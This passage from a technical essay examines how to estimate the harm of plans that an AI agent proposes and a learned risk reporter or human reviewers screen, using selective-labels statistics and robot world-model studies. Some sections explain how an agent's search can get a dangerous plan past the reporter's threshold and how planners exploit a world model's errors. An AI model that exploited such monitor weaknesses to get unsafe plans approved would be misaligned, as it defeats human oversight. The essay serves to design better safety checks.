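The first inequality holds because the average of a minimum can't exceed the minimum of the averages. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies to data-driven decisions in general. The second inequality holds because no choice can be safer than the safest plan. On average, then, the chosen plan's predicted risk is at most its true risk, and with noisy estimates it is usually lower.

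The effect is strongest when the candidate plans are about equally good. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper replaced some wrong simulation results but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If one plan is much safer than all the others, it will usually be chosen because it is safer rather than because of an estimation error in its favor.

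A limit on acceptable risk gives less protection than it seems to when an agent can search for plans that pass. In the example, suppose the reporter passes any plan with an estimated risk below 5%. It will wrongly pass a given plan with a 10% risk about one time in 20. If the agent can try 100 such plans and the reporter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. In practice similar plans get similar estimates, so the true figure would be lower. The agent can get a bad plan passed without intending to deceive, just by searching until one passes.

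How much this matters depends on what the score is for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, separates finding the best option from estimating how good it is. Picking the option with the best raw estimate can be sound, but the estimate itself needs correcting before anyone relies on it. An agent that must execute one of 100 plans may as well take the one with the lowest score, but that plan's raw score is misleading for a reviewer who must decide whether any plan is safe enough to run.

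This bias, unlike the harm in rejected plans, shows up in the log if the chosen plans run. The company would see forecasts of about 2.5% and harm in 10% of cases, and could raise the forecasts to match. But the adjustment would work only for the same kind of search. If the agent later compares 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the forecasts for the chosen plans will be even lower and the old adjustment will be too small.

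The search can also lead the agent away from the plans that have labels. Suppose 50 of the candidates resemble executed plans, so the reporter's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while the other 50 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. All 100 have a true risk of 10%. The lowest estimate will average about 7.8% among the familiar plans and 3.3% among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar plan. If reviewers then reject it because it looks odd, it gets no label and the reporter's error remains uncorrected.

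### World models that have seen mostly success

Selection can affect the world model as well as the reporter that reads it. Robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because people leave out the failed ones. A world model trained on these data can predict a good outcome whatever the robot does.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple result that explains how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only one action for each situation, so that the action is always $a = \pi(x)$ for some rule $\pi$. Take any model $f(x,a)$ that predicts success from the situation and the action. Now define another model that ignores the action:

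$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

For every recorded example, $h(x_i) = f(x_i, a_i)$, so both models fit the data equally well. A model can therefore fit these outcomes even if its predictions don't depend on the action. For example, if an agent always makes a backup before moving a database, we can't tell from its log whether the backup matters.

The result shows only that a model could ignore actions and still fit the data. A network may instead learn what an action does in one situation and apply it to others. An agent that acts with some randomness may also try different actions in similar situations.

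Xu and colleagues also show that this freedom disappears when the data contain the same situation twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with one that fails. A model that ignores actions must give both cases the same chance of success, and the best it can do is 50%. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its total loss on the pair is at least $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. A model that tells the actions apart can bring the loss close to zero.

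Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built *MiraBench* to measure how often robot world models predict success for actions that should fail, such as letting go of an object too early. They call this tendency *optimism bias* and report the share of failures that a model correctly predicts, so a higher score means less bias. They tested 12 model configurations.

Further training on successful robot demonstrations raised the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo model's completion score on ordinary tasks from 14 to 92 out of 100, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger 14-billion-parameter version preserved only 12.8% both before and after the extra training.

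These scores probably overstate the problem somewhat. Yang and colleagues infer from basic physics that their altered actions fail, without executing each one. Xu and colleagues executed the same six types of alteration on simulated tasks, and even at the greatest severity, fewer than half of the altered attempts failed. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so the rate may not carry over, but some of the predictions that *MiraBench* counts as optimistic may have been correct. The drop from 48.7% to 23.1% is more informative than either number alone, because both come from the same test.

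### Failures made on purpose

Xu and colleagues created the missing pairs to repair a model that ignores actions. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed the actions from some point onward, for instance by weakening the grip or tilting the wrist. They executed each altered sequence to see whether it failed. This produced 242 failures and 580 successes, which they added to the original training data of Cosmos Policy, a released robot model that predicts future images and a success score.

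They compared the result with the same model trained for just as long on the original data alone. A score above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. The table also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for the original data and the second is for the data with altered attempts added. The altered attempts all came from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three rows test whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

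| Test tasks | Failures scored as successes | AUROC | Successes scored as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal the repaired model is clearly better at telling success from failure, although it also raises more false alarms. The 30% is the best result of four training runs, which averaged 38%. On LIBERO-10 both models predict failure for almost everything, so they score only 2.5% of failures as successes but 99% of successes as failures. A team that checked only how often its reporter missed a harm would have ranked the models' LIBERO-10 results far above their results on the other three sets of tasks.

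The original training data already contained 300 failed attempts by the robot's own control program, but repeating these more often in training barely changed the optimism. Xu and colleagues then compared training on 140 new failures of the control program with training on 140 constructed failures, keeping the successful examples, the number of failures per task and the length of training the same. The average difference in score between successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the program's own failures and 0.124 with the constructed ones. Training on the program's own failures had mostly lowered the scores of successes and failures together.

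A likely reason is that a constructed failure is identical to its successful partner up to the change. Only 69 of the 140 ordinary failures had a recorded success from the same starting point, and the actions in those pairs differed from the first step. But the comparison also favours the constructed failures, because the test failures were constructed the same way. The researchers note that the two sets also differed in the type and timing of failure, so they don't conclude that ordinary failures are useless.

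Executing the altered sequences mattered because about 70% of those in the training set succeeded despite the botched action. Labelling every altered sequence as a failure reduced the difference in score between successes and failures on the test tasks from 0.282 to 0.103. This is an argument against filling the gaps in a log of plans by marking every rejected plan as harmful.

The repair also depends on which failures someone thought to construct. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilts out of the training data, the share of wrist-tilt failures that the model scored as successes rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in one of two test groups. With wrist tilts included in training, the model caught many more of these failures, but its false alarm rate on harmless tilts rose from 35.0% to 68.4%.

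The method also worked on a physical robot. The share of predictions for failed attempts to move a cup that looked more like success than failure fell from 27 in 30 to 10 in 30. For serious harms, though, a team would need a simulator or an isolated copy of the system.

### What a reporter could read from such a model

*WorldGuide*, a training method by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives more direct evidence about reporters, because the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect failure from a world model's predicted latent states. They first trained the world model on both successes and failures. Some failures came from random disturbances in a simulator and others from half-trained robot controllers, which tend to fail by a narrow margin. The researchers then added pairs of successful and failed attempts that looked almost the same, and trained the model to place the two attempts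 in each pair further apart in its latent space.

The added pairs raised the classifier's AUROC for whole attempts from 0.81 to 0.87. Late in an attempt, when success and failure were about to diverge, it rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Early in an attempt it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, so the pairs did not improve early warning.

The researchers also compared several ways of scoring an action with the world model. Similarity to a picture of the goal separated success from failure no better than guessing, even in the latent space trained on failures, and the model's prediction error did no better (both had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.50). A distance that gave more weight to the features that matter for the outcome reached 0.85. The poor result for goal similarity matters for planners such as RoboJEPA, which rely on it. Failure data can put the relevant information into a world model, but a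 planner or reporter still has to use the features that carry it.

Some world models trained on successes can still predict failure. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted a model called Prophet to a set of robot tasks using only successful demonstrations. When they gave it poor actions, it produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it.

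This evidence is a set of selected examples, with no count of how often Prophet predicted failures correctly. Prophet had also trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots before the researchers adapted it. Those trajectories probably included many different actions in similar situations, so the condition in Xu and colleagues' proof would not hold for Prophet's data as a whole. Broad earlier training may keep a model from ignoring actions, but the DreamDojo results show that later training on successes can still make it worse at predicting failure.

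Failed runs can improve a world model even when imitating them makes a controller worse. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place to the training data. The success rate of a controller that imitated the recorded actions fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. Controllers trained inside a world model improved from 17.3% to 18.5% on average when the world model had learned from the same failures, though this gain was small compared with the variation between training runs. The world model also sometimes predicted success for erratic actions, and training it on such actions made this less common.

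Their experiments also show a planner exploiting a model's errors. Practice inside the world model helped when the controller could depart only moderately from the imitated behaviour, but when they loosened that limit, the controller did worse than plain imitation. A team that removes failed runs to give its agent cleaner examples should therefore keep a copy of those runs for the world model and the reporter, and record how far the agent's new plans depart from the old ones.

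## Estimating harm for plans that were never executed

A team with no simulator to run rejected plans in has to estimate their risk from the log. The log alone doesn't determine that risk, so the team has to assume something about how the reviewers chose if it wants a single figure. At the server company, where the true risk of a proposed plan is 14%, different assumptions give estimates from 4.8% to 26.8%.

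### Bounds without any assumption

The company saw 48 outages in 780 executed plans and knows nothing about the other 220. If none of those would have caused an outage, the risk of a proposed plan is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. If all of them would have, it is 268 in 1,000, or 26.8%. With $e$ for the share of plans that reviewers execute and $p_1$ for the risk among executed plans,

$$e\,p_1 \;\le\; P(Y(1)=1\mid X) \;\le\; e\,p_1 + (1-e).$$

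The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind around 1990. Their width is $1-e$, the share of plans rejected, so collecting more of the same data does not narrow them. The width is zero for a kind of plan that reviewers always execute, and the bounds run from 0% to 100% for a kind they never execute.

If the team is confident in the weak assumption that rejected plans are at least as dangerous as executed ones, the lower bound rises to 6.2%. The team can also work backwards from a decision that depends on whether the average risk exceeds 10%. For that to be true, at least 52 of the 220 rejected plans would have caused outages, a risk of about 24%, or nearly four times that of the executed plans. People may be able to judge whether the reviewers are good enough at spotting dangerous plans to produce that difference, even if they can't say exactly how good the reviewers are.

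The same arithmetic applies to the reviewers' own performance. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) derives the possible range of recall, the share of all good items that a screen lets through, when only accepted items have labels. If the screen accepts a share $a$ of the items and a share $p$ of those are good, recall lies between $ap/(ap+1-a)$ and 1. The company's reviewers accepted 78% of plans, and 732 of the 780 accepted plans were safe. From its log alone, the company can tell only that the reviewers let through between 77% and 100% of the safe plans and stopped between 0% and 82% of the dangerous ones.

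Wide bounds can still be enough to choose between two reporters. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask when a regulator can show that another decision rule would be more accurate than the current one for each of two groups of people, and no less fair between them. They allow labels to be missing for any reason, recorded or not. Their method fills in every missing label with the current rule's prediction, so the current rule makes no errors on those cases. If the other rule still does better, it would do better whatever the missing labels were.

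For example, suppose a current reporter and a new one agree on 800 plans, of which 200 have no label. On another 200 plans, the current reporter predicts no harm and the new one predicts harm. The company executed 160 of these, and 110 caused harm. It rejected the other 40. In the worst case for the new reporter, none of those 40 would have caused harm, so the current reporter makes 110 errors on these 200 plans and the new one makes 50 + 40 = 90. The new reporter therefore makes at least 20 fewer errors, although each reporter's total is uncertain by 240 because 240 plans have no label.

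Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if some alternative beats the current rule for each possible way of filling in the missing outcomes, then a single alternative beats it for all of them. They also give a formula for the largest guaranteed gain. Their result covers yes-or-no outcomes and treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which few teams would accept for dangerous plans. It also requires some observed outcomes of both types for every kind of case, so it doesn't cover plans that nobody ever executes.

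### Weighting by the chance of execution

If reviewers execute one plan in ten of a certain kind, each executed plan of that kind can stand for ten proposed ones. Inverse weighting applies this idea to the whole log. The team estimates from past decisions the chance $e(X_i)$ that reviewers execute a plan with the recorded features $X_i$, divides each observed harm by that chance, and averages over all $n$ proposals:

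$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D_i Y_i}{e(X_i)} .$$

The method needs overlap, and it needs the decision to be unrelated to harm among plans with the same $X$. Both conditions hold at the server company if reviewers record the warning sign. They execute 95% of ordinary plans and 10% of those with the sign, so the estimate is

$$\frac{38}{0.95} + \frac{10}{0.10} = 40 + 100 = 140$$

outages per 1,000 plans, which is correct. But 100 of the 140 come from only 20 executed plans. If 7 of the 20 had caused outages instead of 10, the estimate would have been 110, and if 13 had, it would have been 170. Neither result would be surprising by chance. Analysts often cap large weights to limit this instability, but the cap introduces an error of its own. With no weight allowed above 5, the estimate here drops to 90.

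If nobody records the sign, all plans look the same, each with a 78% chance of execution. The estimate is then 48/0.78, or about 62 outages per 1,000 plans. This matches the 6.2% rate already in the log, so weighting does not change the estimate.

### Modelling the outcome, and combining the two

Another approach is to fit a model $m(X)$ of harm on the executed plans and apply it to every proposal. With the sign recorded, this gives 800 × 5% + 200 × 50% = 140 outages. This method requires the same conditions as weighting. Unlike weighting, it fails where executed plans are scarce by making predictions that depend on the functional form its designers chose. If the company has only executed changes to ten servers or fewer, a straight line and a curve may fit those changes equally well but give very different predictions for a change to fifty.

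*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of labelling bail cases whose outcome nobody observed. Switching between these methods changed the predictions more than switching between types of model did. With one widely used type of model, the main offence and the type of attorney were among the three most important inputs under all five methods, so checking only the most important inputs could have missed how much the predictions had changed.

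*Doubly robust* estimation uses both models. It starts from the outcome model's predictions and then corrects them with the weighted errors on executed plans:

$$\hat P_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,m(X_i) + \frac{D_i\,\big(Y_i - m(X_i)\big)}{e(X_i)}\right].$$

Suppose the outcome model gives plans with the warning sign a 20% risk instead of 50%. Its predictions then add up to 40 + 40 = 80 outages. But the 20 executed plans with the sign caused 10 outages, and the model predicted 4. Dividing the surplus of 6 by 0.10 gives a correction of 60, which raises the total to 140.

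Suppose instead that the outcome model is right, but the team believes that reviewers execute 20% of plans with the sign when they execute 10%. The surplus is then zero, so the wrong weight has no effect and the total is still 140. The method thus gives the right answer if either model is right, but if both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 80 + 6/0.20 = 110.

Liu, Molinari and Velez use an estimator of this type when the recorded data explain who gets a label. They fit the models on one part of the data and score the rest, so that no model scores a case it was fitted on. They warn that the recorded data may not explain who gets a label when people decide on "soft information", such as an interview or an unlogged history. Doubly robust estimation does not correct for this. With the sign unrecorded, $m$ is 6.2% and $e$ is 78%. Both are correct given $X$, but the estimate is again 6.2%.

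### When unrecorded information reverses the ranking

In the cases discussed so far, unrecorded information has made the reporter's estimates too low. It can also make the reporter rank dangerous plans as safer than harmless-looking ones.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 plans, 1,000 look harmless on paper and 1,000 look risky. Causes visible in the plan lead to harm in 20 of the harmless-looking plans and 100 of the risky-looking ones. Hidden causes, such as another team's unannounced repair, lead to harm in 200 plans in each group. No plan has both kinds of cause, so the true risks are 22% and 30%.

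Reviewers approve all the harmless-looking plans, so their harm rate in the log is the true one, 22%. Reviewers investigate the risky-looking plans and execute only 10 of the 200 with the hidden cause and 400 of the other 800, including 50 with the visible cause. The log therefore contains 60 harms in 410 risky-looking plans, or 15%. A reporter trained on it learns to rate risky-looking plans as safer than harmless-looking ones.

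Bayes' rule shows what happened. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposed plans with the hidden cause, and let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the chances that reviewers execute a plan with features $x$ when the hidden cause is present and when it is absent. Among executed plans, the odds of the hidden cause are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{a(x)}{b(x)} .$$

For harmless-looking plans, $a = b = 1$, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. For risky-looking plans, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$, so the odds fall to 1 to 40. The hidden cause is unrelated to how risky a plan looks among proposed plans, but the reviewers' choices make the two related among executed plans.

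Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) derived this formula in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* and tested the idea on heart patients. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Some blockages show clearly on the ECG, while unstable angina may not. Doctors confirm a blocked artery by passing a catheter to the heart, so only patients they send for that procedure get a definite label. Patients sent despite a normal ECG usually have symptoms or blood results that worry the doctor, so among catheterised patients a normal ECG can look like a sign of disease.

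Three ECG models were trained to predict which catheterised patients would need a stent or bypass. They did well among such patients, with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. The models were then used to score more than 65,000 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Their AUROC for predicting major cardiac events in the next 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

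The choice of target made a large difference. A model trained in another hospital to detect complete blockages, which tend to show on the ECG, scored 0.709 on the untested patients, while one trained on unstable angina scored 0.310. Among the tenth of untested patients with the lowest predicted risk under the angina model, 34.3% had a major event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

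A simulation isolated the cause. The researchers made 70% of disease invisible to the model and let testing depend on a clinical signal that the model lacked. They then trained on tested cases and measured the AUROC among untested ones:

| Training method | AUROC among untested cases |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.378 |
| Weighting by recorded inputs | 0.378 |
| Weighting by the true chance of testing, including the unrecorded signal | 0.638 |
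| Training only on the visible kind of disease | 0.638 |

Weighting by recorded inputs did not help, as in the server example. Training only on visible disease restored the ranking without requiring knowledge of why doctors ordered tests. But the resulting probabilities were less accurate than those from the ideal weights (a Brier score of 0.214 against 0.183), because they leave out the invisible disease.

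The evidence from patients is harder to interpret than the simulation. The first three models learned to predict treatment, but the researchers judged them on later cardiac events. The angina model also did worse than guessing at ranking catheterised patients by their risk of those events (0.402), so selection for testing probably doesn't explain all of its failure. Every patient in its training data had undergone angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, and the model may partly have learned to tell angina from heart attacks, which are more dangerous.

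A team training a plan reporter could use the same remedy if it investigates each incident. It would separately label the harm that someone could have foreseen from the plan and the world model's predictions, train the reporter on those labels, and leave hidden causes to the human reviewers. The resulting score would rank plans better but understate their total risk.

### Contraction

Unrecorded information does less damage when plans go to reviewers at random. Each reviewer then gets the same mix of plans, including the same share with hidden dangers, and a plan that one reviewer would reject may run because it went to another. *Contraction*, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses this to compare a model with human decision-makers without filling in missing outcomes. For a plan reporter, the steps are:

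1. Find the reviewer who executes the largest share of plans, and take all $N$ plans that went to that reviewer.
2. Rank the $N_1$ executed ones by the reporter's estimate of risk.
3. Pick an execution rate $r$ to test, usually that of a stricter reviewer, and remove the $N_1 - rN$ riskiest plans.
4. Count the harms among the plans that remain and divide by $N$.

Suppose the server company randomly assigns 1,000 plans to each of two reviewers. Each batch has 800 ordinary plans and 200 with the warning sign. Reviewer A is lenient and executes 95% of the ordinary plans and 20% of those with the warning sign. These 800 plans cause 58 outages. Reviewer B executes 85% of the ordinary plans and 10% of those with the warning sign. These 700 plans cause 44 outages.

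To test a new reporter at B's execution rate, the company removes the 100 plans that the reporter rates riskiest from A's 800. If those 100 caused 25 of A's 58 outages, 33 remain. That is 3.3% of all plans, compared with 4.4% for B, so the reporter did better than B with the same number of executed plans. A reporter whose ratings were unrelated to risk would in effect remove 100 plans at random and leave about 51 outages, more than B's 44.

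The result describes A and the reporter working together, because both approved every remaining plan. The 200 plans that A rejected would have caused 82 outages, and a reporter working alone might approve many of those plans. Contraction provides no data on them, and it can't test a reporter that executes more than the 80% of plans A approved. It also uses only one reviewer's cases, so the sample may be small.

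Random assignment can fail without anyone noticing, for instance if the company gives the hardest plans to its most experienced reviewer. Safeguards can also distort the comparison between reviewers. If reviewer A orders a backup with every risky plan and reviewer B doesn't, their outcomes differ for reasons other than which plans they approve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the method to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The best-known application, to bail, is in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records from New York City to train a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Starting from the lenient judges' releases, the model could match the stricter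 judges' reduction in missed appearances by jailing only about half as many additional people as they did.

The study's most quoted numbers come from a simulation in which the model makes all the decisions. Crime, which in the main analysis means failing to appear in court, fell by up to 24.7% with no increase in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved from similar defendants who went free. They checked how sensitive the results were to these estimates, but the comparison by contraction depends on them much less.

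Human screeners also reject cases for bad reasons. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A team therefore shouldn't assume that every unrecorded reason for a rejection was good.

### Several reviewers as a natural experiment

Contraction tests a finished reporter, whereas training one requires an estimate of risk for each kind of plan. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, get this from the same random assignment. They treat the identity of the decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes whether a case gets a label but has no other connection to the outcome. If $Z$ is a number that identifies the reviewer, their formula for yes-or-no harm is

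$$P(Y(1)=1\mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z\mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z\mid X)} .$$

When two reviewers each get 1,000 plans, this estimate is the difference in the number of harms they let through divided by the difference in the number of plans they executed. For A and B, it is (58 − 44)/(800 − 700) = 14%, which is correct even though nobody recorded the warning sign.

The method works here because A executes 10 percentage points more of each kind of plan than B does. If the two reviewers differed only on ordinary plans, the same formula would give 5%, and if they differed only on plans with the sign, it would give 50%. The ratio measures the risk of the plans on which the reviewers disagree. It equals the risk of all proposed plans only if one reviewer's extra leniency is unrelated to the hidden risk. Chen, Li and Mao prove that some such condition is both necessary and sufficient for their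 formula, and they consider it too strong for many applications. Lenient reviewers probably differ from strict ones most on plans of middling risk.

Without that condition, each reviewer's decisions still bound the risk. A's 58 outages and 200 rejected plans put it between 5.8% and 25.8%, and B's put it between 4.4% and 34.4%. Both reviewers drew from the same pool, so the true risk lies in both ranges. Here A's range falls entirely within B's, so the combined bounds are the same as A's. When reviewers have different blind spots, the overlap can be narrower than any single range. Chen, Li and Mao then train a classifier to keep its error low in the worst case that the bounds allow.

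### Facts from outside the log

A company that has only one reviewer, or a good reason not to assign plans at random, may still have useful information from other sources. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson (2024) model both a patient's risk and the doctor's decision to test, and add "domain constraints". One sets the overall rate of disease to a known figure. Another assumes that doctors test according to risk, except for departures that depend on a few named features.

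The server company can apply the first constraint if it knows from a period before screening began that 14% of such plans cause outages. The 220 rejected plans would then have caused 140 − 48 = 92 outages, an average risk of 42%. This average doesn't show which of the 220 were dangerous, but the second constraint can help. If reviewers judge plans by their risk, except for urgent repairs, then the kinds of non-urgent plans they reject more often are probably more dangerous.

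In a study of cancer, the researchers found that the risks their model inferred predicted diagnoses, and that the testing rules it inferred matched known public-health policy. But a wrong outside figure can distort the estimate. For example, if the company borrowed a rate of 10% from another firm, its estimate for the rejected plans would drop from 42% to 24%. An overall rate also goes out of date when the agent or the planner changes, and software agents change often.

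### Filling the gaps with expert judgement

These methods don't give a useful estimate of harm for a kind of plan that every reviewer rejects. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from experts' decisions where the experts agree and from observed outcomes elsewhere.

In most records only one expert has decided each case, so the records don't directly show whether experts agree. The researchers train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it assigns one decision a very high probability, for example at least 95%. The probability could be high because one expert handles all cases of a certain kind. They therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and drop cases where one expert or very few account for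 the prediction. For the remaining cases, they use the experts' decision as the training label.

On data from a child-maltreatment hotline, this made the model more precise on cases that call workers treated as high-risk but that the recorded outcome missed. That outcome was placement outside the home, which a child in danger may not need.

A reviewer's rejection of a plan is a crude substitute for the plan's outcome. Suppose all reviewers reject all 200 plans with the warning sign. Labelling each of these plans "harmful" gives an estimate of 240 outages per 1,000 plans (40 + 200) instead of 140, because reviewers reasonably reject plans that have only a 50% chance of causing an outage. The reviewers could also agree and be wrong. *Multi-Agent Screening* proves that, for AI screeners, the same pattern of agreement can be compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

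If experts estimate the probability that a rejected plan would have caused harm, a plan rejected out of caution doesn't have to be labelled as certain to cause it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses expert probabilities in a study of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. The hospital's records showed whether 1,068 of them recovered. In the other 1,429 cases, doctors had withdrawn life support or the patient had another fatal complication, so nobody could know whether the patient would have woken up. In earlier research, three to five experts had reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

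The researchers trained a neural network with parameters $\theta$ on both kinds of information. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{known}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j\in U}\big(f_\theta(x_j)-\tilde p_j\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{known}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on patients with known outcomes, $U$ is the set of patients without them, $f_\theta(x_j)$ is the predicted chance of recovery and $\tilde p_j$ is the average expert estimate. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the model towards the experts. A separate weight makes patients who did not recover count for more in $\mathcal L_{\text{known}}$.

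| Network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three networks rank patients with known outcomes almost equally well, so AUROC alone gives little reason to prefer one, but their probabilities are very different. The network trained only on known outcomes gave patients with unknown outcomes much higher chances of recovery than the experts did, as expected with a training set in which 68% of patients had recovered. The network with the strongest pull gave low chances to nearly everyone. Its Brier score of 0.407 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every patient a 50% chance.

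The last column measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy, because their estimates are not outcomes. The networks in the lower rows were also trained with 8 and 32 times the normal weight on patients who did not recover, so the pull towards the experts isn't the only cause of their worse Brier scores. Part of the conflict probably comes from the inputs. The networks were given only nine basic facts about each patient, which may not be enough to separate patients whose treatment doctors stopped from those whose treatment continued. A network given the information the doctors had might match both the outcomes and the experts.

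The server company could ask its reviewers to estimate the probability that each plan they reject would have caused harm. If their estimates average 40% on the 220 rejected plans, the estimated risk of a proposed plan is (48 + 88)/1,000, or 13.6%. If they exaggerate and average 70%, it is 20.2%. The company can check for exaggeration by asking for the same estimate on plans that reviewers approve and comparing it with how often those plans cause harm. Good forecasts on approved plans are some evidence that the forecasts on rejected plans are good too, though reviewers could be accurate about routine work and poor at judging plans that nobody has tried.

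### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on why some plans have no outcome, and a team may be able to use different methods for different parts of its log.

| What the team knows about the screening | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about why reviewers rejected plans | Bounds | As wide as the share of plans rejected |
| Rejected plans were riskier, and by how much at most | Narrower bounds | The limit on the difference is a guess |
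| The log contains every reason related to harm, and every kind of plan sometimes runs | Doubly robust estimation | Relies heavily on rarely executed plans, and one unrecorded reason can spoil it |
| Some reasons are missing, but investigations show which harms were visible in the plan | Training on visible harm only | Understates total risk |
| Plans go at random to reviewers of different strictness, and the team wants to test a reporter | Contraction | Can't test a reporter more lenient than the most lenient reviewer |
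| Plans go at random to different reviewers, and the team wants to estimate risk | Reviewer as instrumental variable, with bounds if leniency depends on hidden risk | Fails if reviewers also add different safeguards |
| The overall rate of harm comes from a reliable outside source | Domain constraints | The rate may belong to different plans or an older agent |
| Reviewers never execute some kinds of plan | Expert probabilities, stored separately from observed outcomes | The log can't show whether the experts are right |

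## Executing some doubtful plans to learn their outcomes

If a team can't tell from its log how dangerous the rejected plans are, it can execute a few of them to find out. From its log alone, the server company can only place the risk of a proposed plan between 4.8% and 26.8%, because 220 of the 1,000 plans were rejected and have no outcome. If the company picks 22 of those 220 at random and runs them, it should expect about nine outages. It would then estimate the risk of the rejected plans at about 42% and the risk of all proposals at 14%, with a 95% range of roughly 9% to 19% for all proposals. The company doesn't need to know why the reviewers rejected these plans, because it chooses which ones to run at random.

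Nine outages is a lot of harm, so the company should run the experiment only if the result could change a decision. That is most likely when reviewers never execute a kind of plan, or when plausible assumptions about the log give estimates both above and below the acceptable risk. If every plausible estimate is far above the acceptable risk, the company can keep rejecting such plans without an experiment.

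### Apple tasting

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied a simple version of this problem. A learner inspects apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a plan reporter, tasting corresponds to executing the plan.

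The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, define it for the worst possible sequence of cases. For one sequence of $T$ plans it is

$$R(T) = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf 1\{\hat y_t \neq y_t\}\right] - \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf 1\{h(x_t)\neq y_t\},$$

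where $x_t$ is the plan, $\hat y_t$ is 1 if the learner executes it, $y_t$ is 1 if it is safe, and $\mathcal H$ is the set of rules under consideration. If the best rule makes 50 mistakes on 10,000 plans and the learner makes 350, the regret is 300.

A learner that never explores can repeat the same mistake forever. Suppose exactly one of an agent's many kinds of plan is safe, and nobody knows which. A reporter that rejects everything is right about almost every kind, but if the agent keeps proposing the safe kind, the reporter is wrong every time and no outcome ever reveals the error. If instead exactly one kind is harmful, the company can execute everything until the first harm, which identifies the harmful kind after one mistake.

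Long and colleagues' solution is to execute a small random share of the plans that the learner would reject. Raman and colleagues reproduce the proof, which starts from a learner that would wrongly execute at most $M_+$ plans and wrongly reject at most $M_-$ if it saw every outcome. The new learner executes whatever the original would execute, and also executes each plan that the original would reject with probability $q$. Its mistakes have three sources:

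- The original learner's wrong executions number at most $M_+$.
- Random executions of harmful plans number at most $qT$ on average.
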